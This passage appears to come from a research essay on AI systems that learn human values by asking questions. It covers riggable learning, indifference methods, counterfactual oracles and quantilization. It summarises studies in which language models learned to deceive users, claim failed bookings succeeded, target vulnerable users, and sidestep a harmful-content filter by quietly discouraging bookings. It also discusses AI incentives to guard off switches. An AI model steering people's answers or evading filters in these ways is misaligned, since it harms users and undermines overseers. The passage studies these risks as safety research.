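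Armstrong gives a similar example in *Reward function learning*, a forum post from 2018. A robot can find out whether to cook or wash by asking an adult, or by asking an infant who answers at random. The infant is nearer, so the robot asks the infant. Armstrong and his co-authors give a more extreme example using chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the agent plays the side the coin names. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rewards without changing sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chances remain 50–50 either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still reverses the rewards because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

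In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong calls such cases unstable because they generally don't last once the agent can gain extra information. For example, if the robot found out what the infant was going to say, it could choose between the infant and the adult according to which answer it preferred.

Armstrong's 2015 paper describes a related problem in which the agent avoids learning a fact even though the average stays fixed. The agent can make either cakes or deaths. It knows that it will be able to make three of one but only one of the other, and that it will find out which before it acts. With its values split evenly between the two, it expects to score 1.5. A reliable source is about to announce that the moral choice is whichever is harder to make. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the harder thing and score 1, so it would rather not hear it. Yet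 the chance that cake is right is 50% whether or not it hears the announcement. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay fixed given any fact, such as that cakes are hard to make. He isn't sure how to build an agent that meets this condition, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful.

Even an uninfluenceable process can lead to the wrong values. "Learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is a process that never learns anything. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* objects that being uninfluenceable doesn't protect people from manipulation either. In the commenter's example, an agent's reward function is fixed from the beginning and measures how much its teacher smiles, so the agent has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile, with drugs if necessary. The household could have the same problem after an honest interview.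 If the winning value model ranked outcomes by how contented people said they were, the acting system would have a reason to influence what they said.

### Does conservation of expected evidence remove the motive?

For ordinary facts, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't plan to change its own mind in a particular direction. Take a hypothesis H and an observation that will turn out to be either o or not-o. Then

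P(H | o) × P(o) + P(H | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(H)

Conservation of expected evidence means that the average of the agent's possible future beliefs equals its present belief. A person who expects to be 80% sure of rain after reading the forecast should be 80% sure already.

In the comments on *Reward function learning*, the reader who compared value learning to fitting a curve argued that the AI could solve the problem by asking for the answers with the highest value of information. Armstrong replied that this could be extremely manipulative. If some series of questions would probably lead to the conclusion that a person wants the AI to turn them into a drugged pleasure-seeker who never changes again, the AI would have a motive to find those questions. The reader responded that an answer the AI can already predict contains no information. If the part of the AI that scores the candidates obeys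 conservation of expected evidence, it can never expect a series of questions to raise or lower a candidate's score on average. The AI might still ask about the drugs if it was truly unsure, and the reader thought people would want it to.

Armstrong replied that this condition is exactly his definition of an unriggable process. A prior and an update rule aren't enough for an AI to meet it. For example, the condition fails if the AI's program treats a human's answer as permission to pursue something rather than as evidence about what the human wants. Even when the condition holds, some manipulation remains possible, as the examples of the infant and the chess game show.

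We can test both positions with the cake-or-death numbers. In the table, "by its own count" means the score the learner expects. The score in the last column is based on what people wanted before the interview.

| The learner's assumptions about the leading question | Neutral, by its own count | Leading, by its own count | What the leading question is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say "death" 80% of the time whatever they want, so the answer means nothing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
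| People answer it truthfully (this is wrong) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| People say "death" 80% of the time, and the answer counts as the truth | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.42 |
| It makes 80% of people want death, and their new wishes are what counts | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.42 |

The reader's argument holds for the learner with a correct response model, which has no reason to ask leading questions. It also holds, in a way, for the learner that wrongly trusts the leading question. That learner expects to hear "death" only 10% of the time, so it sees no advantage in asking. But it has no reason to avoid the question either, and if it does ask, it will usually reach the wrong conclusion. A wrong response model doesn't by itself give a learner a motive to steer, as long as the learner uses the same model to predict and interpret answers. The reader accepted that an AI with confident and wildly wrong beliefs about people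 would be a disaster, and thought preventing this was a problem for statistics.

The learner has a motive to steer answers when the way it predicts them is inconsistent with the way it interprets them, as when it correctly predicts the effect of a leading question but then takes the answer as the truth. Designers could easily build such a learner by accident. For example, they might give it a language model that is good at guessing what people will say, but write the rule for updating on answers themselves.

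The learner in the last row of the table is harder to fault because it makes no mistake about people. Its question changes what they want, and they answer truthfully. If the designers define the right value model by what people want at the end of the interview, the learner gains by changing what they want, and better predictions only help it do so. Conservation of expected evidence would hold again if the definition referred to what people wanted before the interview. Armstrong would object that many people have no settled wishes at that point.

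Handing over a single value model leaves a further gap, because conservation fixes a model's average probability at the end of the interview but not how often that model ends up the most probable. In another invented example, 40 of 100 households fit the warmth model and 60 fit the thrift model. Every warmth household would say yes to a certain question, as would half of the thrift households, and the response model describes this correctly. The learner gets 70 yeses. It gives the warmth model a probability of 40/70, or about 57%, after each yes and zero after each no. The average is still 40%, but the warmth model is the more probable one in 70 households, although it fits only 40.

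A learner that scores better when the warmth model wins would choose this question over one that reveals the truth, even though all its beliefs are correct. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, its beliefs are uninfluenceable, but choosing the leading model makes the process riggable. A strict threshold reduces the effect a lot. If the warmth model must reach 95% to win, conservation means it can win in at most 0.40 ÷ 0.95 of households, or about 42 of the 100.

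Armstrong expects some rigging to remain in any realistic design. He says that anything involving human feedback is generally riggable because the agent's actions affect the feedback, and that people may have to accept a little rigging in exchange for other benefits. He and his co-authors add that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The alternative is to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking."

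### When training chooses the questions

These calculations assume a learner that predicts the effect of each question. Most current systems learn from results instead, which changes the outcome for the learner that wrongly trusts the leading question. That learner predicts no difference between its two questions, but its past interviews would show one. Those with the leading question would have ended in the death model 80% of the time and scored 2.6 on average. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so it would favour the leading question, and the learner could come to steer the answers without ever predicting that effect.

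Rewarding the learner for reducing its uncertainty wouldn't necessarily prevent it from steering the answers. Suppose its response model includes a 10% random error rate for every question, and it initially assigns a 90% probability to cake, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The answer "cake" reduces this to about 0.1 bits, while "death" raises it to 1 bit. Training the learner to maximise the measured drop in uncertainty would therefore favour question wordings that elicit "cake," the answer it already rated more likely.

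Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. The models had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in most conversations. When all the users rewarded some kind of bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. They encouraged harmful plans, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, agreed with extreme opinions, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

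In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of the users easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and behaved badly only with them, even when they weren't described as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly registered the change.

Safeguards helped only in part. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" That question makes no false statement, and a person checking a menu might well approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*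 (2026) similarly warns that training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers call some of the feedback unrealistic. Simulated users are still a common tool, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work in which they show promise for improving language models.

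Later work with real users shows a milder version of the problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so they first trained a separate model on a million examples to predict hearts. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. Its tone had become more positive and bubbly, and it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. People often use hearts to end a conversation warmly, and over-trained versions began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Adding these lines was an easy way to get hearts without necessarily giving people anything they valued more.

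The wording of a question can also change what a system learns from the answers. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the researchers varied only the question they used to ask for people's preferences. They wrote versions to fit different assumptions about how people judge behaviour, much like different response models. Reward functions learned from answers to the reworded questions led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from answers to a neutral question. The researchers' wording helped because it brought people's answers closer to what the learning method assumed. A learner that could choose the wording itself might use the same method for other purposes.

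A system can also steer people because somebody tells it to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models the role of a company's chat assistant and told them to promote whichever of two options they would not normally recommend. Fourteen did so, and twelve used the customer's distress or money troubles as an argument. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies promoting the chosen option rose from about 14% to 54%. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never complied. These systems hadn't learned the goal from feedback, so the study provides little evidence about whether a question-asking learner would develop such a goal. But it suggests that a learner with such a goal would already be able to use what people reveal about themselves to pursue it.

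*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model tries to manipulate people separately from how well it succeeds. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the results from 10,101 participants, how often a model tries doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

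These language models could all write whole replies, offer advice and flatter people, which a learner with a fixed menu can't do. Williams and colleagues' model could recognise the vulnerable 2% because its input included a description of each user, which a few yes-or-no answers don't provide. Williams and colleagues also trained their models on the user's rating, while a question-asking learner doesn't have to receive any reward from the household.

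The protection is weaker if a company trains one learner on interviews with a million households. The learner could then pick up, by trial and error, effects too small for designers to find. Designers would need nearly 10,000 people for each version of a question to detect a wording that shifts the share of yeses by two percentage points. The training data would contain that many answers to any question asked in 1% of the interviews.

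## Ways to keep questions from steering answers

A learner has an incentive to steer the answers when some of them bring it more reward than others. Designers could remove that incentive by adjusting the rewards to make up the difference, so that every answer is worth the same to the learner. Armstrong calls this indifference and first suggested it for off switches, which an AI has a reason to guard if it knows about them. He proposed changing the AI's rewards so that shutting down is worth exactly as much to it as carrying on. Designers could also make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the switch, but a false belief might have unpredictable effects on a very capable system.

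### Making every answer pay the same

Indifference can also cover a change of values. Suppose an agent is pursuing a utility function u when an answer tells it to pursue v instead. At that moment it receives the payment

E(u | no change) − E(v | change)

The first term is the score the agent would have expected if it had kept its old values, and the second is the score it expects under the new ones. The forum post *indifference and compensatory rewards* treats all indifference methods as compensatory rewards of this kind. The first term only makes sense if the change could fail, so Armstrong sends the instruction through a device that has a tiny chance of permanently blocking it. He proves that the agent will pursue u until the change and v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by hurrying or preventing the change. The agent can therefore hold its current values firmly and still accept new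 ones. *Proper value learning through indifference* points out that this firmness matters because values that change too easily hardly count as values.

The cake-or-death learner that takes any answer as the truth assigns a 90% probability to people wanting cake. It scores 1 for satisfying the cake model and 3 for satisfying the death model, so it expects a score of 0.9 if it bakes a cake without asking.

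| Answer | Score it then expects | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cake" | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Death" | 3 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| It doesn't ask | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Without the reward adjustment, the learner expected 2.6 from the leading question and 1.2 from the neutral one. With it, the learner expects 0.9 from either, so it has no reason to mislead people. It also has no reason to ask them anything, and if asking takes even a little effort, it won't ask. Designers can force it to ask twenty questions, but it will have no preference for informative ones. *Learning values versus indifference* describes this as a general trade-off. An agent with ordinary uncertainty about its values has an incentive to learn more about them but may also have an incentive to manipulate the result, while an indifferent agent has neither.

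The same post considers a compromise in which the agent would score equally well whichever values turned out to be right, but reports many problems with it. In the cake-or-death example, designers could lower the value of satisfying the death model from 3 to 1. Asking either question would then be worth 1, compared with 0.9 for not asking. The learner would score higher by asking, but it would still gain nothing by choosing the neutral question over the leading one.

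Armstrong mentions other weaknesses. Because the extra reward makes up for whatever the agent loses when its values change, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build helpers without one.

### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare several ways to remove the motive, using the example of a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. The robot gets a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Half the customers are under 18, and the robot guesses correctly from their looks two times in three. It can ask for identification, but it loses 1 each time it does. A human also checks one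 customer in a hundred at random and deducts 1 for a wrong decision. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, its average reward is about 0.50 per customer. If it gives them to everyone, the average is 0.99. The robot hands out the wristbands that later increase its reward, much as a steering learner produces the answers that increase its own.

One solution is to reward the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. Handing out extra wristbands doesn't change what a check would have found, and the robot only needs to estimate that, so it doesn't have to check anyone.

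Armstrong and colleagues apply the same method to learning a reward function. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If they tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if they had never switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing. The formal version needs a default policy π, meaning a fixed way for the agent to behave, and sets

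P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

For each possible environment μ, the agent considers the histories h that the default policy could produce and the reward function R it would learn from each. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so this method makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

In the grid world with the two parents, the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. In one version, each parent was equally likely to name either career, whatever the other said. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and expected a reward of 5.2, but it earned only 2.45 when judged by what the mother would have said. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

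For the household, the default could be an interview in which a person reads out twenty fixed questions. The learner could still ask its own questions, but it would use the answers only to work out what the household would have said in the default interview. It would then learn very little from a yes to "Would you like your bedroom lovely and warm tonight?", provided it had an accurate estimate of how strongly that question leads people to say yes.

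However, the result can be no better than the default interview. If the default contains a leading question, the learner will work out the biased answer. If the household has no settled view, the default determines which of its possible answers counts. The method also excludes some useful things the household learns. Suppose the household discovers during the real interview that the cold bedroom is growing mould and changes its mind. The learner must still use the answer the household would have given without knowing this, unless the designers thought to mention mould in the default interview.

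Another method gives humans more control. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward the concert robot for its drinks only when a human has checked the customer's identification. Since the robot can't affect who gets checked, it does best by serving people it believes to be adults. Designers could similarly send a human interviewer to one household in a hundred, chosen at random, and score the learner only on how well its value model matches what the interviewer found. The interviewer would have to visit before the learner asks its questions, because otherwise the learner could improve its score by changing the household's mind.

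### Incentive and ability

The counterfactual Oracle also relies on chance. In Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, people ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price three months from now. Usually they switch the Oracle off with a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it. The reward is

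R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that rewards an honest estimate most, such as −(F − o)². The Oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it has no reason to put a manipulative message in one. It does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

An answer that is correct for a world where nobody reads it can be wrong once people do. In a test with imaginary companies, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the Oracle correctly predicted a profit of 6 for a world in which nobody knew the forecast, publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 7.8. Training reduced the Oracle's error to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. People also mustn't ask a second Oracle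 the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first might expect this and base its answer on a world where people read the second Oracle's answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why the lottery works. Its diagrams connect an agent's decision, the relevant parts of the world and the agent's reward with arrows from causes to effects. The method first removes arrows for information that doesn't help the agent decide. If a chain of the remaining arrows leads from some part of the world to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to influence that part. The agent can influence it if a chain leads there from its decision.

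An ordinary Oracle's answer affects the world when people read it, and the world affects the Oracle's reward by determining whether the answer turns out to be right. An Oracle that predicts a company's bankruptcy could therefore frighten investors into making the prediction come true. With a counterfactual Oracle, people always remove one of these links. If they read the answer, the world doesn't affect the reward, and if they don't read it, the answer doesn't affect the world.

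This doesn't carry over to an AI that asks the questions:

| Arrangement | Incentive to influence people | Ability to influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual Oracle, people read the answer | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual Oracle, nobody reads the answer | Yes | No |
| Learner scored on an interview | Yes | Yes |
| Learner whose questions nobody reads | Yes | No, but it gets no answers |

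An Oracle that predicts a share price can be rewarded for a prediction nobody reads, because the price will still exist to check it against. The household's answer exists only if someone reads the learner's question, so removing the learner's influence on the household would also remove its source of information.

Designers can still choose what kind of incentive the learner has. Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on a step counter. A more accurate step counter would help the system by giving it better information. More exercise would also help, by directly improving the fitness the system is trying to maximise. Scoring the learner on what the household wanted before the interview leaves it only an incentive to get better information, for instance by asking when nobody is tired. Somebody still has to find out what the household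 wanted beforehand. Their analysis also covers only a single decision, while an interview has many, and their diagrams can show incentives that don't exist under the actual probabilities.

Another option is to turn the learner back into an Oracle. People would write the questions, and the learner would predict each household's answers. In one household in a hundred, chosen at random, a person would ask the questions without seeing the predictions, and the learner would be scored on its accuracy. For the rest, nobody would ask the questions, and the designers would use the predictions instead. The learner would then never communicate with a household before being scored. But it would learn to predict people's answers to questions that other people wrote, so any bias in the wording would affect what it learned.

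### Choosing from the better questions at random

All these methods require designers to know what the learner gains and from what. Quantilization is meant to limit the damage when they get this wrong. The learner starts with a supply of ordinary questions, such as ones survey writers have used, ranks them by its own score, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the method as a draw from the top q-quantile of a base distribution, here the distribution of questions in the ordinary supply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

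There is a simple limit on how much harm the learner can do. Let P(x) be the chance of drawing question x from the ordinary supply and h(x) the harm it does, which is never negative. Quantilization raises the chance of each question in the best-scoring fraction to P(x)/q and lowers the chance of every other question to zero. (A question on the boundary may fall partly inside the fraction.) So

expected harm = Σ_best (P(x)/q) × h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_all P(x) × h(x)

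The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of asking ordinary questions at random. In an invented example, one ordinary question in a million is harmful:

| q | Greatest risk per question | Greatest risk over twenty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any ordinary question) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

These figures assume the worst case, in which every harmful question is among the best-scoring ones. If a harmful question scored highest, a learner that always chose the top-scoring question would ask it every time.

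The limit is much less reassuring when the learner has few questions to choose from. If one of a thousand equally likely questions is harmful and q is 0.01, the learner picks from ten questions. If the harmful one is among them, the learner has a 10% chance of asking it each time, and an 88% chance of asking it at least once in twenty independent picks from the same ten.

Quantilization also gives little protection against faults that are common among ordinary questions. Suppose 5% of survey questions lean towards warmth. If a learner gains when the warmth model wins, its best-scoring 1% could consist entirely of such questions. The formula allows this, since 100 times 5% is more than 100%. The survey experiments on wording and order suggest that such mild bias is much more common than one question in a million.

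Some questions do harm only in combination, such as a question about the baby followed by one about the bill. If the learner quantilizes each question separately with q at 0.01, a particular series of twenty can become up to 100^20, or 10^40, times as likely as in an ordinary interview. Designers could limit this factor to 100 by having the learner rank plans for whole interviews and pick one at random from the best 1%. But the learner would then have less than seven bits of choice for the entire interview, compared with about 200 if it could choose each question freely from a menu of a thousand.

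Nobody has a good rule for choosing q either. *Embedded Agency* asks how designers should estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose designers must set its threshold, and leaves open whether an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

### Dialogic Reinforcement Learning

Kosoy's Dialogic Reinforcement Learning combines quantilization with several other safeguards. She called her description preliminary, but it is probably the most complete plan for an AI that learns about people by asking them questions. The AI should eventually serve its user as well as the user's knowledge allows, including their knowledge of their own values. Unlike the question-only design, it can also act in the world. It begins with a safe default, such as doing nothing or imitating a human,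 and departs from that default as it learns.

The AI asks formal questions about its model of the world, which includes the conversation itself. It could ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. It annotates each question with an explanation in ordinary language. The user can accept, reject or grade the annotation, and then answer the question if they can. Over time, the AI and the user build a shared vocabulary, in which new terms rely on ones the user already understands.

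Kosoy recognises that the AI could use these questions to attack the user. She proposes quantilizing the choice of question, assuming that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one. This assumption seems plausible for a question that could drive someone to release a dangerous AI, but much less so for one that leans slightly towards warmth, which an AI could find by accident. To guard against deceptive annotations, she would have the AI write a second text that tries to refute the first, so the user hears both sides.

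The proposal requires little of the user. If they refuse to answer, the AI works with the answers it can get. If two answers contradict each other, it explains the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. If the user changes their mind, it believes the later answer. This rule could encourage steering, since an AI that prefers one answer could keep asking until it hears that answer and then stop. In Kosoy's first description, the AI also explains the trade-offs between the possible answers and asks for a committed answer just before it does something irreversible.

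Her later notes deal with changes of mind more carefully. The AI treats the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with their own beliefs and values. It can then tell whether a user has learned more about what they value or their values have changed, and it has an incentive to encourage the learning and avoid the change. She accepts that ordinary questions may get different answers when asked in a different order, but thinks the AI could safely learn any of the equally plausible interpretations. In the 1948 experiment on press freedom, this would mean that either answer about communist reporters was good enough. That seems reasonable unless the AI has a stake in the answer, because it could then choose whichever order produces the answer that suits its goals.

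The main guarantee also fails if the AI cannot model the user's beliefs accurately. Kosoy therefore wants a second guarantee that running the AI will not leave the user worse off than following the safe default. She admits this may conflict with having the AI argue against its own annotations, because the AI could become certain how a user would answer a question but never certain that no counterargument would change the answer.

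As another safeguard, the AI gives a small probability to all its assumptions being wrong, in which case it should shut down at once. It assumes the user can understand a very short question about this without any annotation. If it becomes confident enough that the user would ever say yes without having been manipulated, it shuts down. Kosoy says this only strengthens a system that is already nearly safe, since the user may realise the danger too late.

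#### The formal game

Kosoy reduced the problem to a game precise enough for proofs. The AI can ask an annotated question or take an action. An action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. A "good" question gets a number that reflects the user's beliefs, a "bad" one gets no answer, and an "ugly" one ends the game with a reward of zero. The AI doesn't know what the user believes or which questions are ugly, but it starts with probabilities for both. The task is to find assumptions under which the AI needs few questions to come close to the best reward, as judged by the user's beliefs.

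The risk the AI will take of asking an ugly question depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 if it acts now and 0.9 if it first gets an answer to a question, while an ugly question earns 0. It should ask if the chance that the question is ugly is below one third, because two thirds of 0.9 is 0.6. Taking that much risk would be reckless if an ugly question permanently ruins the user's judgment. If ordinary results instead ranged from 0.990 to 0.999, the AI would accept a risk of no more than about 0.9%. Designers would therefore have to decide how bad an ugly question is compared with an ordinary bad result, such as a chilly bedroom.

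Kosoy proposed the game as a research topic and invited both positive and negative results. There seems to be no published proof for Dialogic Reinforcement Learning as a whole. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* has the closest result. It proves a limit on how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance when it can't see its reward directly but can estimate it with experiments that may have downsides. Asking a person a question resembles such an experiment, but the proof doesn't cover annotations, debate or users who change their minds.

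### Asking in more than one way

A simpler safeguard is to ask the same thing in several wordings and treat the matter as undecided if the answers disagree. In the invented example, 95% of warmth households and 80% of thrift households say yes to the "lovely and warm" question. When asked a second question, "Would you really pay extra every night just to heat a bedroom?", 95% of thrift households and 80% of warmth households say no. Among households with the same values, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the other.

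| Household values | Both answers favour warmth | Both answers favour thrift | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| Thrift | 4% | 19% | 77% |

With the first question alone, the learner would misclassify 80% of thrift households. With both questions, it misclassifies 4% but leaves 77% unclassified. Of the households it classifies, it puts about 83% in the right group. One neutral question with a 10% error rate would do better, so finding a neutral question is better than balancing two leading ones.

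The wordings also have to lean in different directions. If both questions lean towards warmth, the answers could agree because of that shared bias. A learner that can choose the wordings could therefore pick ones that make the answers agree, or ones that make them disagree to keep the matter undecided, so designers would have to choose the sets of questions in advance.

Designers could also compare interviewers with opposite goals. In a comment on *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, a reader suggests having one AI argue for a plan before one human judge and a second AI argue against it before another. If the judges' reactions are wildly incompatible, the AIs have probably done something strange to the judges. In the household example, one learner could gain when households favor warmth and another when they favor thrift, and each could interview half of a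 large group of similar households. If both usually got the answer that benefited them, the answers would depend more on the interviewers than on the households. The check doesn't reveal what the households really want, and it works only if the two learners are about equally persuasive.

### Asking people how to ask

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested that a well-motivated AI needn't work out human values in full. It could describe the options and their consequences clearly and ask people what they want. If their answer depends on how the question is worded, the AI could ask which wording they prefer. For instance, it could ask the household whether a question about heating should mention the bill.

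Armstrong's *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, based on discussions with Rebecca Gorman, argues that an AI must already understand human values well to ask about them well. An AI that wanted to harm people could follow the rules for asking and still defeat their purpose. Even an AI that only wanted to follow the rules could fill the universe with imitation humans who approved of everything. Shah's proposal therefore relies mostly on the AI being well motivated.

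Armstrong thinks even a well-motivated AI would have trouble knowing when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a waste of time, but it matters if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. To tell the difference, the AI has to know that people care about cats. One could tell it to ask how to word a question whenever it could get any answer it wanted by choosing the wording. But an AI that is very good at predicting people might always be able to do this, and would then have to ask how to word every question, even one about moving six centimetres.

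A question about wording can also be leading. "Should we tell you what it costs?" and "Should we bother you with the bill?" offer the household the same choice. If they get different answers, the AI would have to ask which of the two wordings to use. Eventually somebody has to choose a wording without asking. A general question about wording may still be worth asking, because the household can settle it once, before the AI knows which answers it will get.

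The reply to Armstrong in the comments is that people help each other without fully knowing each other's values. Alice can ask Bob sensible questions about what he wants. She could probably help an alien too. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as believing that saying a certain word creates the worst possible universe. Armstrong thinks that if the alien were strange enough, Alice would read human assumptions into what it said unless she understood how it thought. The reply is that she should first learn how it thinks, and be very cautious until she has. An intelligent Alice ought to manage that, even if behaviour alone doesn't logically determine what someone values.

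For an AI that can hold long conversations and watch how people live, the optimistic side seems more convincing. A learner limited to twenty yes-or-no questions is worse off than Alice because it can't learn how people think during the interview. It has to start with that knowledge, from its designers or from earlier training. The two sides are closer to agreement by the end of the post. Both accept that an AI needs enough basic assumptions about people to work out the rest, and Armstrong suggests that an AI that also learns values in other ways might ask better questions and learn more from the answers.

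### Manipulation and explanation

Forbidding manipulation would make most of this simpler, but some people who work on AI safety doubt that anyone can define it without also ruling out honest explanation. People explaining something complicated and skilled manipulators both simplify, leave out details and choose what to emphasise. Requiring the truth doesn't solve the problem, because true statements can mislead people when arranged in a certain order. The remaining difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. This is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for it would give the AI a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in the listener.

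Others find this too pessimistic. Teachers test understanding all the time, and even if simple definitions of manipulation fail, a better one may exist. It may also be easier to define explanation and allow only that, much as security engineers often prefer to list what is permitted rather than what is banned. The sceptics reply that even deciding what counts as a good lesson depends on values, since some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination.

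Better understanding can also leave someone worse off. Suppose a gambler thinks one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. The gambler is wrong about both but correctly prefers the second. If someone then shows the gambler accurate records for the second machine only, the gambler will learn that it pays 2/3 and switch to the first, which is worse but which the gambler still thinks pays 1. Doing this on purpose looks a lot like manipulation, even though the records are accurate.

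Asking about preferences raises the same problem. A question about the baby or the bill can shift a household's attention without giving it new information, so a test of understanding would not detect the shift.

Even the sceptics think some practices are extreme enough to ban, and they expect an AI whose values are close to ours to have less reason to manipulate us. Designers can rule out questions that contain threats or false claims without a complete definition of manipulation. But they have to rely on their own values to decide whether the learner should mention the baby or the bill first.
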